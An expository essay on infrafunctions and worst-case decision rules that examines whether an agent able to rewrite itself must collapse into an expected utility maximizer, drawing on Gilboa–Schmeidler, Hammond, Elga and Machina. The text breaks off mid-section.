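# Infrafunctions and whether worst-case agents stay stable when they can rewrite themselves

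## Utility functions, sets of them, and the worst-case rule

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. An infrafunction scores a plan by the worst result it gets across many utility functions. Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, introduced infrafunctions in 2023 as part of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm or program) can learn and act in a world too complex for it to describe fully. There is an old argument that an agent that judges every plan by its worst case, and can rewrite its own code, will turn itself into an ordinary maximizer of one utility function. Appel tries to show mathematically that it need not.

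### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it, begins with an agent's preferences over prospects. The simplest kind of prospect is a lottery, a probability distribution over options or outcomes. "A for certain" is a lottery, and so is "A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/2". If u is a utility function and the lottery L gives outcome x the probability L(x), the expected utility of L is the weighted average

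E_L[u] = the sum, over all outcomes x, of L(x) · u(x).

An expected utility maximizer picks a lottery with the highest expected value of its utility function u. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some u. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so adding 10 to every utility or doubling them all doesn't change the agent's choices.

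The expected utility of a random mixture of two options is a weighted average of their expected utilities, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. An expected utility maximizer therefore never gains by randomizing, though it loses nothing by randomizing among options that tie for best.

### When the odds are unclear

Under the standard theory, the agent needs an exact probability for everything that bears on its choice, but it often has no basis for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this problem with an example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more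 likely than blue and the second requires the opposite.

An agent can also represent its beliefs with a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so it has a worst member. The encyclopedia entry compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, and the members' probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

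Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, an agent chooses the plan whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0. The bet on red scores 1/3, because every member of the set gives red that probability. The bet on blue scores 0, because one member gives blue a probability of 0. "Not red" scores 2/3 and "not blue" scores 1/3, so the rule reproduces both of the popular choices. This is only modest evidence that the rule describes a real attitude, because the encyclopedia entry also reports experiments in which the pattern was rarer than the literature had assumed. It also gives a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an edge.

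The rule scores a plan by its worst expected utility across the set of distributions, not by its worst outcome. Any of the four bets can lose, so a rule based only on worst outcomes would score them all 0 and could not rank them. Making the set convex by adding mixtures never lowers a plan's score, because a mixture of two distributions gives the plan an expected utility between those the two distributions give it.

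Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in their 1989 paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They weakened the independence axiom of the older theory, which says that if you prefer f to g, you must still prefer f when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option h. They required this only when h gives the same result however the world turns out. They then added an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Together with ordering, continuity and monotonicity conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences match the minimum of expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities, with one utility function throughout. Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that the set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between everything. Like von Neumann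 and Morgenstern's result, this theorem describes the pattern in an agent's preferences, which an agent can fit without storing a list of distributions.

### When the values are unclear

In the urn the agent knows what it wants and lacks the odds. The reverse also happens. An executor must spend a bequest under a will that two careful readers understand differently, and the author of the will is dead. Option A is perfect on the first reading and worthless on the second. Option B is the opposite. Option C is a compromise that either reading rates as mediocre. Write u1 and u2 for the utilities on the two readings:

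| | A | B | C | Fair coin between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The worst-case rule also works with a set of utility functions in place of the set of probabilities. A lottery's score is the lower of its expected utilities under u1 and u2. A scores 0 because of u2, B scores 0 because of u1, and C scores 0.4, its expected utility under both functions. The fair coin scores higher than all three.

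No other lottery does better. If a lottery gives A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c, its expected utilities are a + 0.4c and b + 0.4c. These add up to 1 − 0.2c, so the smaller is at most 0.5 − 0.1c. Only the lottery with equal weight on A and B and none on C reaches 0.5. The agent takes the minimum over u1 and u2 for the lottery as a whole, before the coin lands. If it took the minimum after the toss, it would hold either A or B and score 0 either way.

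Here the agent strictly prefers a fair coin toss between A and B to either A or B, which no expected utility maximizer can do. The agent also violates the full independence axiom, because A and B tie at 0, but mixing each of them half and half with B turns A into the fair coin toss, which scores 0.5, and leaves B at 0.

Economists studied sets of utility functions well before infrafunctions. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an agent to rank lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. The agent knows the odds but is unsure how to value the outcomes. *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) similarly interprets a preference for mixtures as pessimism about how to value consequences or about one's future tastes.

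A set of utility functions and a credal set can lead to identical arithmetic. If we relabel u1 and u2 as two states of the world, keep a single utility function, and let the credal set contain every distribution over the two states, the table doesn't change. The interpretation still matters, because an agent unsure about the state of the world can often investigate, whereas the executor may have nothing left to investigate. The scales of the utility functions matter too. Multiplying a lone utility function by ten doesn't change which option is best, but multiplying u1 by ten and leaving u2 alone changes the best lottery from a fair coin to one that gives A a probability of only 1/11. Whoever writes down a set of utility functions therefore has to judge how their scales compare.

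### Plans, later choices and successors

So far the agent has made a single choice. Usually it acts, observes something and acts again, so we score its policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. If a light will show red or green and the agent must then take A, B or C, it has nine deterministic policies, such as "A if red, C if green", and infinitely many randomized ones. Each policy, together with the way the world responds, produces a lottery over complete histories. The worst-case rule applies to that lottery as it did to the coin.

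A policy that looks best at the start may not look best halfway through. Dynamic consistency requires later choices to carry out the plan that was best at the start. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) words this as a requirement that updated preferences respect the choices made in advance for each contingency. An executor violates dynamic consistency by tossing the coin, seeing it land on A, rescoring A at 0 and switching to C.

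Dynamic consistency concerns an agent's choices, while reflective stability concerns its way of choosing. The successor is whatever makes the later choices, whether that is the agent unchanged, a rewritten version of it, or a machine it builds. An agent is reflectively stable if, by its present standard, it sees no gain in replacing its way of choosing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, uses a somewhat stricter definition, under which the agent, given the choice, will build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. His example of an agent that fails this test is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. It will approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it may equally approve of a maximizer, which would also clear the threshold. The satisficer gains nothing from the switch by its own standard, but that standard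 doesn't prevent it from switching.

The words "in the relevant respect" allow an agent to be stable in one property and unstable in another. The 2024 paper *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* likewise defines reflective stability for a single property of an AI system, which the system preserves when it has the option of modifying itself. A stable property need not be a good one. Yudkowsky's example is a utility function that counts only paperclips, which is stable because an agent that has it will try to build only more agents like itself.

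Dynamic consistency and reflective stability are connected but distinct. If an agent can foresee that it will abandon its best plan, it has a reason, by its present standard, to install a successor that will stick to the plan. A failure of dynamic consistency therefore tends to come with a failure of reflective stability, at least where rewriting takes few resources and the abandoned plan was worth something. But an agent might carry out every plan it makes and still, like the satisficer, hand over to something quite different.

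### From economics to infrafunctions

The worst-case rule was part of statistics by 1950, when Abraham Wald published *Statistical Decision Functions*. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms of 1989 made it a standard model in economics. Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) gives update rules under which such an agent can make Ellsberg's choices and remain dynamically consistent. Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published infra-Bayesianism online in late 2020. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP in March 2021 that she had connected the existing theory of imprecise probability to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting. She and Appel also had to generalize imprecise probability, because updating each distribution in a credal set separately leads a worst-case agent away from its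 original plan. They replaced the distributions with objects that also record how well the agent would have done had events gone otherwise. Appel introduced infrafunctions in 2023 by applying the same construction to utilities instead of beliefs.

### What it would mean to collapse

The claim that a worst-case agent collapses into an expected utility maximizer can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

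It may be a claim about what the agent would choose. On this reading, the agent examines how it decides, finds that some expected utility maximizer would do better by the agent's current worst-case standard, and becomes that maximizer. In the executor's problem, the agent has little reason to do this, because a successor that maximized u1 would take A, one that maximized u2 would take B, and the agent scores both at 0.

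It may instead be the claim that, on one problem, some utility function ranks the agent's actual choice as best. This is much easier to satisfy. If the executor has no coin and must name A, B or C outright, the worst-case rule selects C, and so does the maximizer of any utility function that puts C on top. Someone who saw only this decision could not tell the two agents apart, but the worst-case agent has not changed, and its next decision may reveal the difference.

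The strongest claim is that one fixed utility function reproduces the agent's behaviour on every problem. The executor's example refutes this for worst-case agents in general. The agent takes C when offered A and C, and a coin toss between the two would lower its score. It also takes C when offered B and C. But when offered all three and a coin, it tosses the coin to choose between A and B. An expected utility maximizer that prefers C to both A and B must also prefer C to every lottery between A and B, so it could never make the third choice.

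Economists have also used the word "collapse" for preferences that lose their worst-case character altogether. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* recounts how Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider imposed a stronger form of dynamic consistency on Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents. They had to restrict the events on which such an agent may update to avoid a collapse to expected utility.

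## The argument that a self-modifying agent becomes an expected utility maximizer

Two arguments support the claim that an agent able to rewrite itself will become an expected utility maximizer. The narrow one is that an agent with a single utility function gains nothing by choosing at random, so it has a reason to remove randomness from its own code. The broad one is that an agent that does what it planned to do must have a single utility function.

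### Why a maximizer removes its own randomness

Designers may want an agent to randomize for several reasons. Random exploration helps a learning system find better actions, and a system that imitates people has to reproduce the spread of their choices. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a reference distribution, randomizes to avoid pursuing its utility function too hard. All these agents sometimes take an option they rate below the best one.

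Proposition 1 of *Infrafunctions Proofs*, the companion to Appel's 2023 introduction of infrafunctions, shows why that is a weakness. A lottery maximizes the expected value of a bounded utility function u if and only if it puts all its probability on options that maximize u.

For the first half of the proof, suppose a lottery gives positive probability p to an option x, although another option y has higher utility. Moving that probability from x to y, with the rest of the lottery unchanged, raises expected utility by p · (u(y) − u(x)), which is positive, so the original lottery was not optimal. For the second half, suppose a lottery gives probability only to the best options, which all have the same utility m. Its expected utility is then m. Any other lottery's expected utility is an average of utilities no greater than m, so it can't be higher.

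Suppose A is worth 1 to an agent and B is worth 0.9, and the agent's code selects A nine times in ten and B otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.99 per decision, while a version that always selected A would get 1. Over ten thousand decisions, switching to that version would raise expected utility by 100, so the agent has a reason to rewrite its code if the rewriting itself loses less utility than that.

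The proposition applies to whole policies as well as to single acts, so it also covers an agent that takes B at random to learn from the result. If trying B is worthwhile as an experiment, some deterministic policy that schedules the trials has at least as high an expected utility as the policy that leaves them to chance. This assumes that the agent remembers what it has done and that the world responds only to its acts, not to the probabilities with which it chose them.

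The argument does not apply to the executor of the previous section, who tosses a fair coin between A and B because two readings of a will disagree. The proof relies on improving a lottery by moving probability to an option with higher utility. For the executor, moving probability from B to A raises expected utility under u1 and lowers it under u2 by the same amount. The lottery's score is the lower of the two expected utilities, so any move away from the fair coin reduces it.

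So the narrow argument applies only to an agent that already has a single utility function. Anyone who wants to use it against a worst-case agent must first show that a stable agent can't have a set of utility functions instead.

### From keeping plans to expected utility

The broad argument tries to show this in four steps:

1. A stable agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. If it foresaw that it would abandon the plan, it would have a reason to rewrite itself.
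2. When a later choice arrives, the agent judges it only by what can still happen.
3. The agent's ranking of options is complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or rates them equal.
4. Its preferences therefore satisfy the independence axiom and, given a continuity condition, fit expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom to allow the worst-case rule. An agent satisfies the original axiom if, for all lotteries L, M and N and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, it rates L at least as highly as M exactly when it rates αL + (1 − α)N at least as highly as αM + (1 − α)N.

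The economist Peter Hammond derived the axiom from assumptions about behaviour over time in a 1988 paper. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restated the argument for cases where all the probabilities are known. He works with decision trees. A tree has points where the agent acts, points where chance acts with fixed probabilities, and endpoints that carry consequences. A rule of behaviour specifies at least one acceptable move at every point where the agent acts, and Hammond imposes three conditions on the rule:

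- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule covers every finite tree that anyone could draw.
- **Consistency:** at any point in a tree, the rule permits the same moves as it would if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem.
- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule leads to the same selection from them, however different the trees look.

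We can derive independence by comparing two trees. In the first, the agent chooses between the mixtures αL + (1 − α)N and αM + (1 − α)N. In the second, a chance event comes first, after which the agent either receives N, with probability 1 − α, or chooses between L and M, with probability α. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that both trees offer the same pair of lotteries, so consequentialism requires the same selection from both. Consistency requires the agent, once it gets to choose between L and M, to choose as it would if N had never been a possibility. Its choice between the mixtures must therefore match its choice between L and M, which is the independence axiom.

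Hammond's consistency condition is step 2 of the broad argument. Many economists call that step "consequentialism", but Hammond uses the word for a different condition. His consequentialism supplies step 1, because an agent that ends up with the same lottery whether it picks a plan outright or moves through the tree has carried out its plan.

These three conditions do not quite imply expected utility maximization. Hammond's counterexample is an agent that first makes the best consequence as probable as possible, and considers the second-best only to break ties. Its preferences satisfy independence, but no utility function represents them, because no increase in the probability of the second-best consequence makes up for any decrease in the probability of the best. Hammond excludes such agents by adding a continuity condition. If an option remains acceptable as the probabilities in a decision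 tree approach a limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit. With this condition added, the agent's behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

The executor can't satisfy steps 1 and 2 together. For example, a coin toss could decide whether the executor has a choice. On tails, option B goes ahead. On heads, the executor picks A or the compromise C. The plan "A on heads" is a fair toss between A and B, so it scores 0.5. The plan "C on heads" has an expected utility of 0.2 under u1 and 0.7 under u2, so it scores 0.2. The executor therefore plans to take A. But if heads comes up and the executor judges only what can still happen, A scores 0 and C scores 0.4, so it takes C.

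An executor who foresees this can gain by modifying itself. Judged from the start, a successor that sticks to A is worth 0.5, while the unmodified executor is worth 0.2. The successor gets the whole gain just by keeping to the plan, and it doesn't need to maximize any expected utility to do that. Step 1 therefore gives an unstable agent a reason to change, but the argument needs step 2 to conclude that the agent becomes an expected utility maximizer.

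Hammond regards his consistency condition as almost a tautology. An agent that has reached a point in the tree faces only the part of the tree that follows, and an earlier recommendation does not by itself bind the agent. The one exception he allows is an earlier resolution that matters ethically. A full description of the consequences should then include the resolution and whether the agent kept it.

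Hammond's later version of the argument, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), replaces these conditions with a requirement that the agent avoid results it could have known it would regret. In an example he borrows from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks small. Then he realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. If he bought it, he would be regretting a foreseeable mistake rather than bad luck. Hammond shows that avoiding such regret throughout every decision tree requires complete and transitive preferences, the independence axiom, and a related principle for events without given probabilities. He notes that this last principle rules out the models inspired by Ellsberg's urn that use sets of probabilities.

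Hammond's theorem derives completeness rather than assuming it, but the result is weaker than it sounds. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a summary of Hammond's 1988 paper. A language model wrote the summary, and Hammond endorsed it. In the discussion that followed, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorem shows only that one can describe the agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete, and Grilo agreed. The rule has to permit at least one move at every point, and when it permits both of two options, under the theorem they are equally good, but an agent that found them incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way.

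### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers an agent that cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and is unsure whether some claim H is true, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent knows it will be offered two bets in quick succession and will learn nothing about H in between. Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga holds that any perfectly rational agent will take at least one.

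An agent with a single probability p for H always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet 1 has an expected payoff of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet 2 has an expected payoff of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

Now let the agent's credal set contain every probability of H from 0.1 to 0.8. The table gives each policy's expected payoff and the lowest value of that payoff over the set.

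| Policy | Expected payoff | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | 0 | 0 |
| Take bet 1 only | 15 − 25p | −5, at p = 0.8 |
| Take bet 2 only | 25p − 10 | −7.5, at p = 0.1 |
| Take both bets | 5 | 5 |

An agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both and gives up a sure $5, while an agent that applies the rule to whole policies takes both. The first agent goes wrong by assuming that H is likely when it assesses bet 1 and unlikely when it assesses bet 2. No single member of the set is bad for both bets. The two separate worst cases add up to −$12.50, but the worst case for the pair is a profit of $5.

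Elga originally listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule among those that permit an agent to refuse both bets. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld objected in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule in print in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

The agent doesn't have to commit in advance. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works backwards from the second bet. If the agent has taken bet 1, taking bet 2 as well guarantees 5, while refusing it has a worst case of −5, so the agent will take it. If the agent has refused bet 1, taking bet 2 has a worst case of −7.5, while refusing it has a worst case of 0, so the agent will refuse it. An agent that foresees this knows that its first decision is between a sure 5 and nothing.

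Foresight helps here because the worst-case rule determines what the agent will do next. Mahtani contrasts this rule with a permissive one, under which an agent may take any option that is best according to some probability in its range. After taking bet 1, such an agent may refuse bet 2, because at p = 0.1 bet 1 alone has an expected payoff of 12.5. The agent can't predict its second choice from its rule, so it can't plan for that choice.

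Mahtani thinks the worst-case reply fails. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably, which undermines the prediction the reply depends on. The objection seems most serious for a person, whose range of probabilities has no definite bounds. A program with an explicit credal set and a fixed decision rule could calculate its next choice.

Elga's bets threaten worst-case agents less than Hammond's trees do. When the agent considers bet 2, bet 1 is still unresolved, so its payoff is still among the possible outcomes. The agent can therefore collect its $5 while fully accepting step 2. The executor cannot appeal to an unresolved outcome in this way, because heads has already ruled out the branch in which B goes ahead. Elga's errata list other problems with the worst-case rule, including that it can lead an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

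Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. The most important one appears in his example of Sally, who cares only about money. Elga compares a situation where she has already refused bet 1 and is now considering bet 2 with a situation where bet 2 is the only bet she is ever offered. The money at stake is the same in both, so he concludes that rationality can't require her to take bet 2 in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other. He uses this against the proposal that an agent who refuses bet 1 should plan to take bet 2 and then keep to the plan. Elga writes that if breaking a plan has no cost that Sally cares about, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

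Sally's case doesn't count against the worst-case agent, which refuses bet 2 in both situations. It does take bet 2 if it already holds bet 1, but then the money at stake is different. But Elga's reasoning relies on the same general principle as step 2, that what might have happened can't give an agent a reason now. Elga acknowledges that some philosophers reject this principle. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resolute choice, the view that in certain circumstances a rational agent follows its plan even when the plan no longer serves its current desires, because agents who do so fare better.

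### The parent's coin

The economist Mark Machina argued against step 2 in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He imagines a parent with one treat and two children. The parent would be equally happy to give it to either child, but strictly prefers to toss a fair coin. The daughter wins the toss. The son then points out that the parent prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to the daughter, and asks for another toss.

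If only what can still happen matters, the son is right, because the parent prefers another toss to giving the treat to the daughter. The same reasoning would apply after every later toss, so the parent would never hand over the treat. If each toss cost a penny, the parent would keep losing money. Machina's parent instead tells the son that he has had his chance and gives the treat to the daughter.

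The parent is consistent, because the fair toss gave the son a chance of winning. That chance was part of what made the toss better than a gift to either child, and his losing doesn't change that. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarizes Machina's method, in which the agent derives its later preferences from its original ones by accounting for the risk it has already borne, so the two always agree.

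Let V be the score that the agent gives to whole lotteries at the start. Suppose its plan leads to N with probability 1 − α, and with probability α to a point where it must choose. On arriving there, the agent scores an option X by V(αX + (1 − α)N), which still includes the branch that did not happen, rather than by V(X). After heads, the executor would therefore score A by the value of a fair toss between A and B, which is 0.5, and C by the value of a fair toss between C and B, which is 0.2, so it takes A, as planned. An agent that reasons like this carries out its best plan whatever the shape of V, so it does not need the independence axiom.

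Hammond answers by describing the consequences in more detail, so that "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat by decree" count as different consequences. If the parent values the first more, an ordinary utility function over these more detailed consequences fits everything the parent does. This is natural in the parent's case, since the children care how the decision was made.

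It is much less natural for the executor, who doesn't care about fairness and tosses the coin only as a hedge between two readings. To fit the executor's behaviour, the description of "A goes ahead" would have to record which options lost the toss and how likely each had been. Once consequences include this history, the two trees in Hammond's derivation of independence no longer have the same consequences, and the derivation fails. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if the description of consequences can grow without limit, and he would rather argue about which consequences ought to count. But then his theorem can't settle whether a worst-case agent is unstable, because the answer depends on whether the branches that did not happen ought to count.

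Machina's example shows that an agent can reject step 2 without becoming incoherent. But it then has to remember the branches that never happened, how likely they were, and how well its plan would have done in them, whereas an expected utility maximizer can forget them all.

### The premise each agent denies

An agent that has one utility function but randomizes over unequal options can't reject any of the argument's premises. Randomizing is worse by its own standard than choosing the best option, so it will remove the randomness when it can do so with little effort.

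A worst-case agent that rescores its options from scratch after every observation judges them only by what can still happen, but it abandons plans that it had rated best. This agent is unstable, because by its present standard it would gain from a successor that kept to the plan. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* partly defends such an agent by using a weaker requirement of dynamic consistency. Agents with sets of probabilities meet this requirement when what they learn reduces the imprecision, as when someone tells them about the proportions of the colours in Ellsberg's urn.

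A worst-case agent that keeps scoring whole policies as events unfold sticks to its plans but violates the assumption that only what can still happen matters. Machina's parent is an example, as is an agent with an infrafunction, whose update rule makes the result of a coin toss binding. An agent that keeps a set of utility functions but doesn't use the worst-case rule to choose between them violates the assumption that its ranking is complete. Hammond's agent that puts the best consequence before everything else keeps its plans and satisfies both assumptions, but violates continuity.

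## What an infrafunction is and what behaviour it produces

An infrafunction gives every lottery a score and can be described in two ways. The first lists a set of utility functions and scores each lottery by its lowest expected utility over the set, as the executor does with u1 and u2. The second requires only that the scores satisfy two conditions on their shape. Appel's Fundamental Theorem of Infrafunctions shows that both descriptions cover exactly the same scoring rules. An agent whose scores meet the two conditions therefore behaves as if it were guarding against the worst of some set of utility functions, whether or not it stores such a set.

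### Two descriptions of the same scores

Let X be the set of options, let μ be a lottery over them, and let μ(u) be the expected utility of μ under a utility function u. X can be any finite set, or an infinite one if it is a compact metric space, which means that distances between options are defined and every sequence of options has a subsequence that converges to an option in X.

Under the theorem, each concave, upper-semicontinuous score F on lotteries corresponds to exactly one closed, convex, upper-complete set S of continuous utility functions, and the reverse. Minus infinity is allowed as a score. To get the score from the set, take

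F(μ) = the infimum, over all u in S, of μ(u).

The infimum of a collection of numbers is its minimum if it has one, and otherwise the largest number below all of them. The set recovered from the score F consists of every continuous function u for which μ(u) is at least F(μ) at every lottery μ.

A score is concave if a mixture of two lotteries always scores at least the average of their scores, weighted by the mixing probabilities. The executor scores A and B at 0 each and the fair coin between them at 0.5, which is above their average of 0. For an expected utility maximizer, the mixture scores exactly the average, which also satisfies the definition, so every ordinary utility function is an infrafunction too.

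A score is upper-semicontinuous if it never drops suddenly at a limit. Suppose an agent scored each lottery by its probability of A, but gave a score of 0 to the lottery where A is certain. A probability of 0.99 would beat 0.9, and 0.999 would beat 0.99, but no lottery would be best. Upper semicontinuity guarantees that at least one lottery has the highest score.

A set is upper-complete if, whenever it contains u, it also contains every continuous function that is at least as high as u on every option. These extra functions never lower the minimum, so adding them changes no score. The theorem includes this condition because many different lists of utility functions produce the same scores, and each way of scoring the options has to correspond to one set. For the executor, that set contains every utility function that gives A and B non-negative values adding up to at least 1, and gives C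 at least 0.4. An executor with this infinite set makes the same choices as one with only u1 and u2.

### Why the theorem holds

Scoring a lottery by its worst-case expected utility over a set S of utility functions gives a concave score F. Under every u in S, a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries L and M has the average of their expected utilities, which are at least F(L) and F(M). The mixture's score is therefore at least the average of F(L) and F(M). F is also upper semicontinuous, by a similar argument, because expected utility under any fixed u is continuous.

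The other direction is harder. Given a concave, upper-semicontinuous score F, we need enough utility functions to recover it. We can picture the lotteries as points on a floor, with each lottery's score as a height above it. The region on or under the graph of F is convex because F is concave, and closed because F is upper-semicontinuous. If h is slightly above F(L) for some lottery L, the point at height h over L is outside the region, so by the Hahn–Banach theorem a flat sheet (a hyperplane) passes between the point and the region. With only two options, the graph is a curve and the sheet is a straight line just above it.

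A flat sheet over the lotteries is the expected value of some continuous function plus a constant. Because probabilities add up to 1, we can add the constant to the function, so the sheet is the expected utility of some u. This expected utility is never below F, so u belongs to the set, and at L it is less than h. We can choose h as close to F(L) as we like, so the infimum over the set at L is F(L). The theorem needs concavity because if the graph had a dip, no flat sheet could reach into it without cutting through the graph on either side.

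We still have to show that going from a set to its score and back adds no new functions. Suppose v is not in S. Since S is closed and convex, a second use of Hahn–Banach gives a weighting of the options under which v totals less than every member of S, by some margin. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, we could take a member of S and keep raising its utility on that option. It would stay in S, because S is upper-complete, but its weighted total would eventually fall below v's. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to 1. They then form a lottery on which v's expected utility is below the score, so v is not in the recovered set.

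### The minimum that isn't always there

In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (2023), the economists Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine prove the same theorem, that a score is an infimum of expected utilities exactly when it is concave and upper-semicontinuous. They were correcting a 2002 theorem by Maccheroni, who assumed continuity, a preference for mixtures, and that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with the best outcome never changes which of them the agent prefers. He concluded that the infimum is always a minimum, meaning that some member of the set attains the worst case.

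Corrao and his co-authors give a counterexample with three outcomes, the best of which scores 0. The lotteries form a triangle, and those that score −1 form an arc of a circle that touches two of its sides. Suppose some utility function attained the minimum at one of the points where the arc touches a side. The lotteries it gave −1 would have to lie on the line tangent to the arc there, which is the side itself. That side ends at the corner for the best outcome, so the utility function would give the best outcome −1. This is below the outcome's score of 0, so the function can't be in the set.

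An infrafunction's score for a lottery is the infimum of the expected utilities given by a set of utility functions, and sometimes no function in the set attains it. For example, suppose a lottery gives option A with probability a and option B with probability b, and its score is √(ab). The corresponding set contains every utility function that gives A a positive value x and B a positive value y with xy at least 1/4. Getting A for certain scores 0, but no function in the set gives A a value of exactly 0. The value of A can be 0.01 if the value of B is 25, or 0.001 if the value of B is 250. A credal set over finitely many states always has a worst member because probabilities cannot exceed 1, whereas utilities have no upper limit.

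This example is also a counterexample to a conjecture that Appel left open, if the conjecture is read as a special case of the Fundamental Theorem's correspondence. Appel conjectured that continuous scores correspond to sets whose minimal members have a compact closure, where a member is minimal if no other member lies at or below it on every option. For finitely many options, compact closure means that the minimal members' values stay within fixed limits. The score √(ab) is continuous, but its minimal functions are those with xy = 1/4, and their values can be arbitrarily large. A corrected version would also have to limit how steeply the score can rise near the edge of the space of lotteries.

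### Liking mixtures and eliciting preferences

An agent can like mixtures without having an infrafunction. Cerreia-Vioglio studies agents who, when two lotteries are equally good, rate any mixture of them at least as highly. This makes the score quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture scores at least as much as the worse of its two parts. An infrafunction must be concave, which is a stronger condition because the mixture must score at least the average of its parts.

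Cerreia-Vioglio proves that these agents also behave as if they took a worst case, but they may first have to transform each expected utility in its own way. For example, an agent unsure how much it dislikes risk could convert each expected utility into the sum of money it would accept in place of the gamble, then take the lowest sum. Converting to dollars lets the agent compare utility functions that have different scales. Maccheroni's agent is the special case that needs no transformation.

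In *Concave Utility Question*, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the foundations of rational choice, replaced von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom with two weaker conditions and asked whether an agent's preferences must then fit a concave score. The two conditions do not guarantee that they will.

There is some evidence that people like mixtures. Cerreia-Vioglio cites Camerer and Ho's review of twenty experiments that tested whether people are indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries. In almost all of them, people were not indifferent. But most of the violations fit a liking for mixtures in only half of the experiments, so the results are clearer evidence against expected utility than for infrafunctions.

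Operations researchers use sets of utility functions because they seldom know a client's utility function exactly. *Preference robust optimization for quasi-concave choice functions* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to a 2015 paper by Armbruster and Delage. The analyst asks the client to compare pairs of gambles, keeps every utility function that fits the answers and has some general properties, and recommends the decision with the highest worst-case expected utility.

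Suppose a risk-averse investor, whose utility is 0 for $0 and 1 for $100, must choose between $70 for certain and a 72% chance of $100. Risk aversion makes the utility function concave in money, so $70 has a utility of at least 0.7. The gamble has an expected utility of exactly 0.72, so the worst-case rule selects it. The analyst then learns that the investor prefers $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. This rules out every utility function in the set that gives $40 a utility below 0.5. The lowest possible utility of $70 rises to 0.75, so the rule now selects the sure $70.

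Wu and his co-authors extend the method to quasi-concave scores and to outcomes with several attributes, and show how to compute the worst case by solving a sequence of linear programs. In their model, a half-and-half mixture of two investments pays half of each, whereas an infrafunction's mixture is a coin toss that selects one of them. An investor may want to split money between two companies but not want to choose one by coin toss.

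### A utility function that may be wrong

Appel's own contribution starts from an agent that has one utility function f but suspects that it contains errors. The agent also has a reference distribution ν over its options, which might describe how a careful person would act. It believes that the true utility function g is close to f on average under ν:

the sum, over all options x, of ν(x) · |f(x) − g(x)| is at most ε.

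Suppose the agent believes nothing about the errors beyond this bound and takes the worst case over every g that satisfies it. This leaves aside how anyone could know such an ε.

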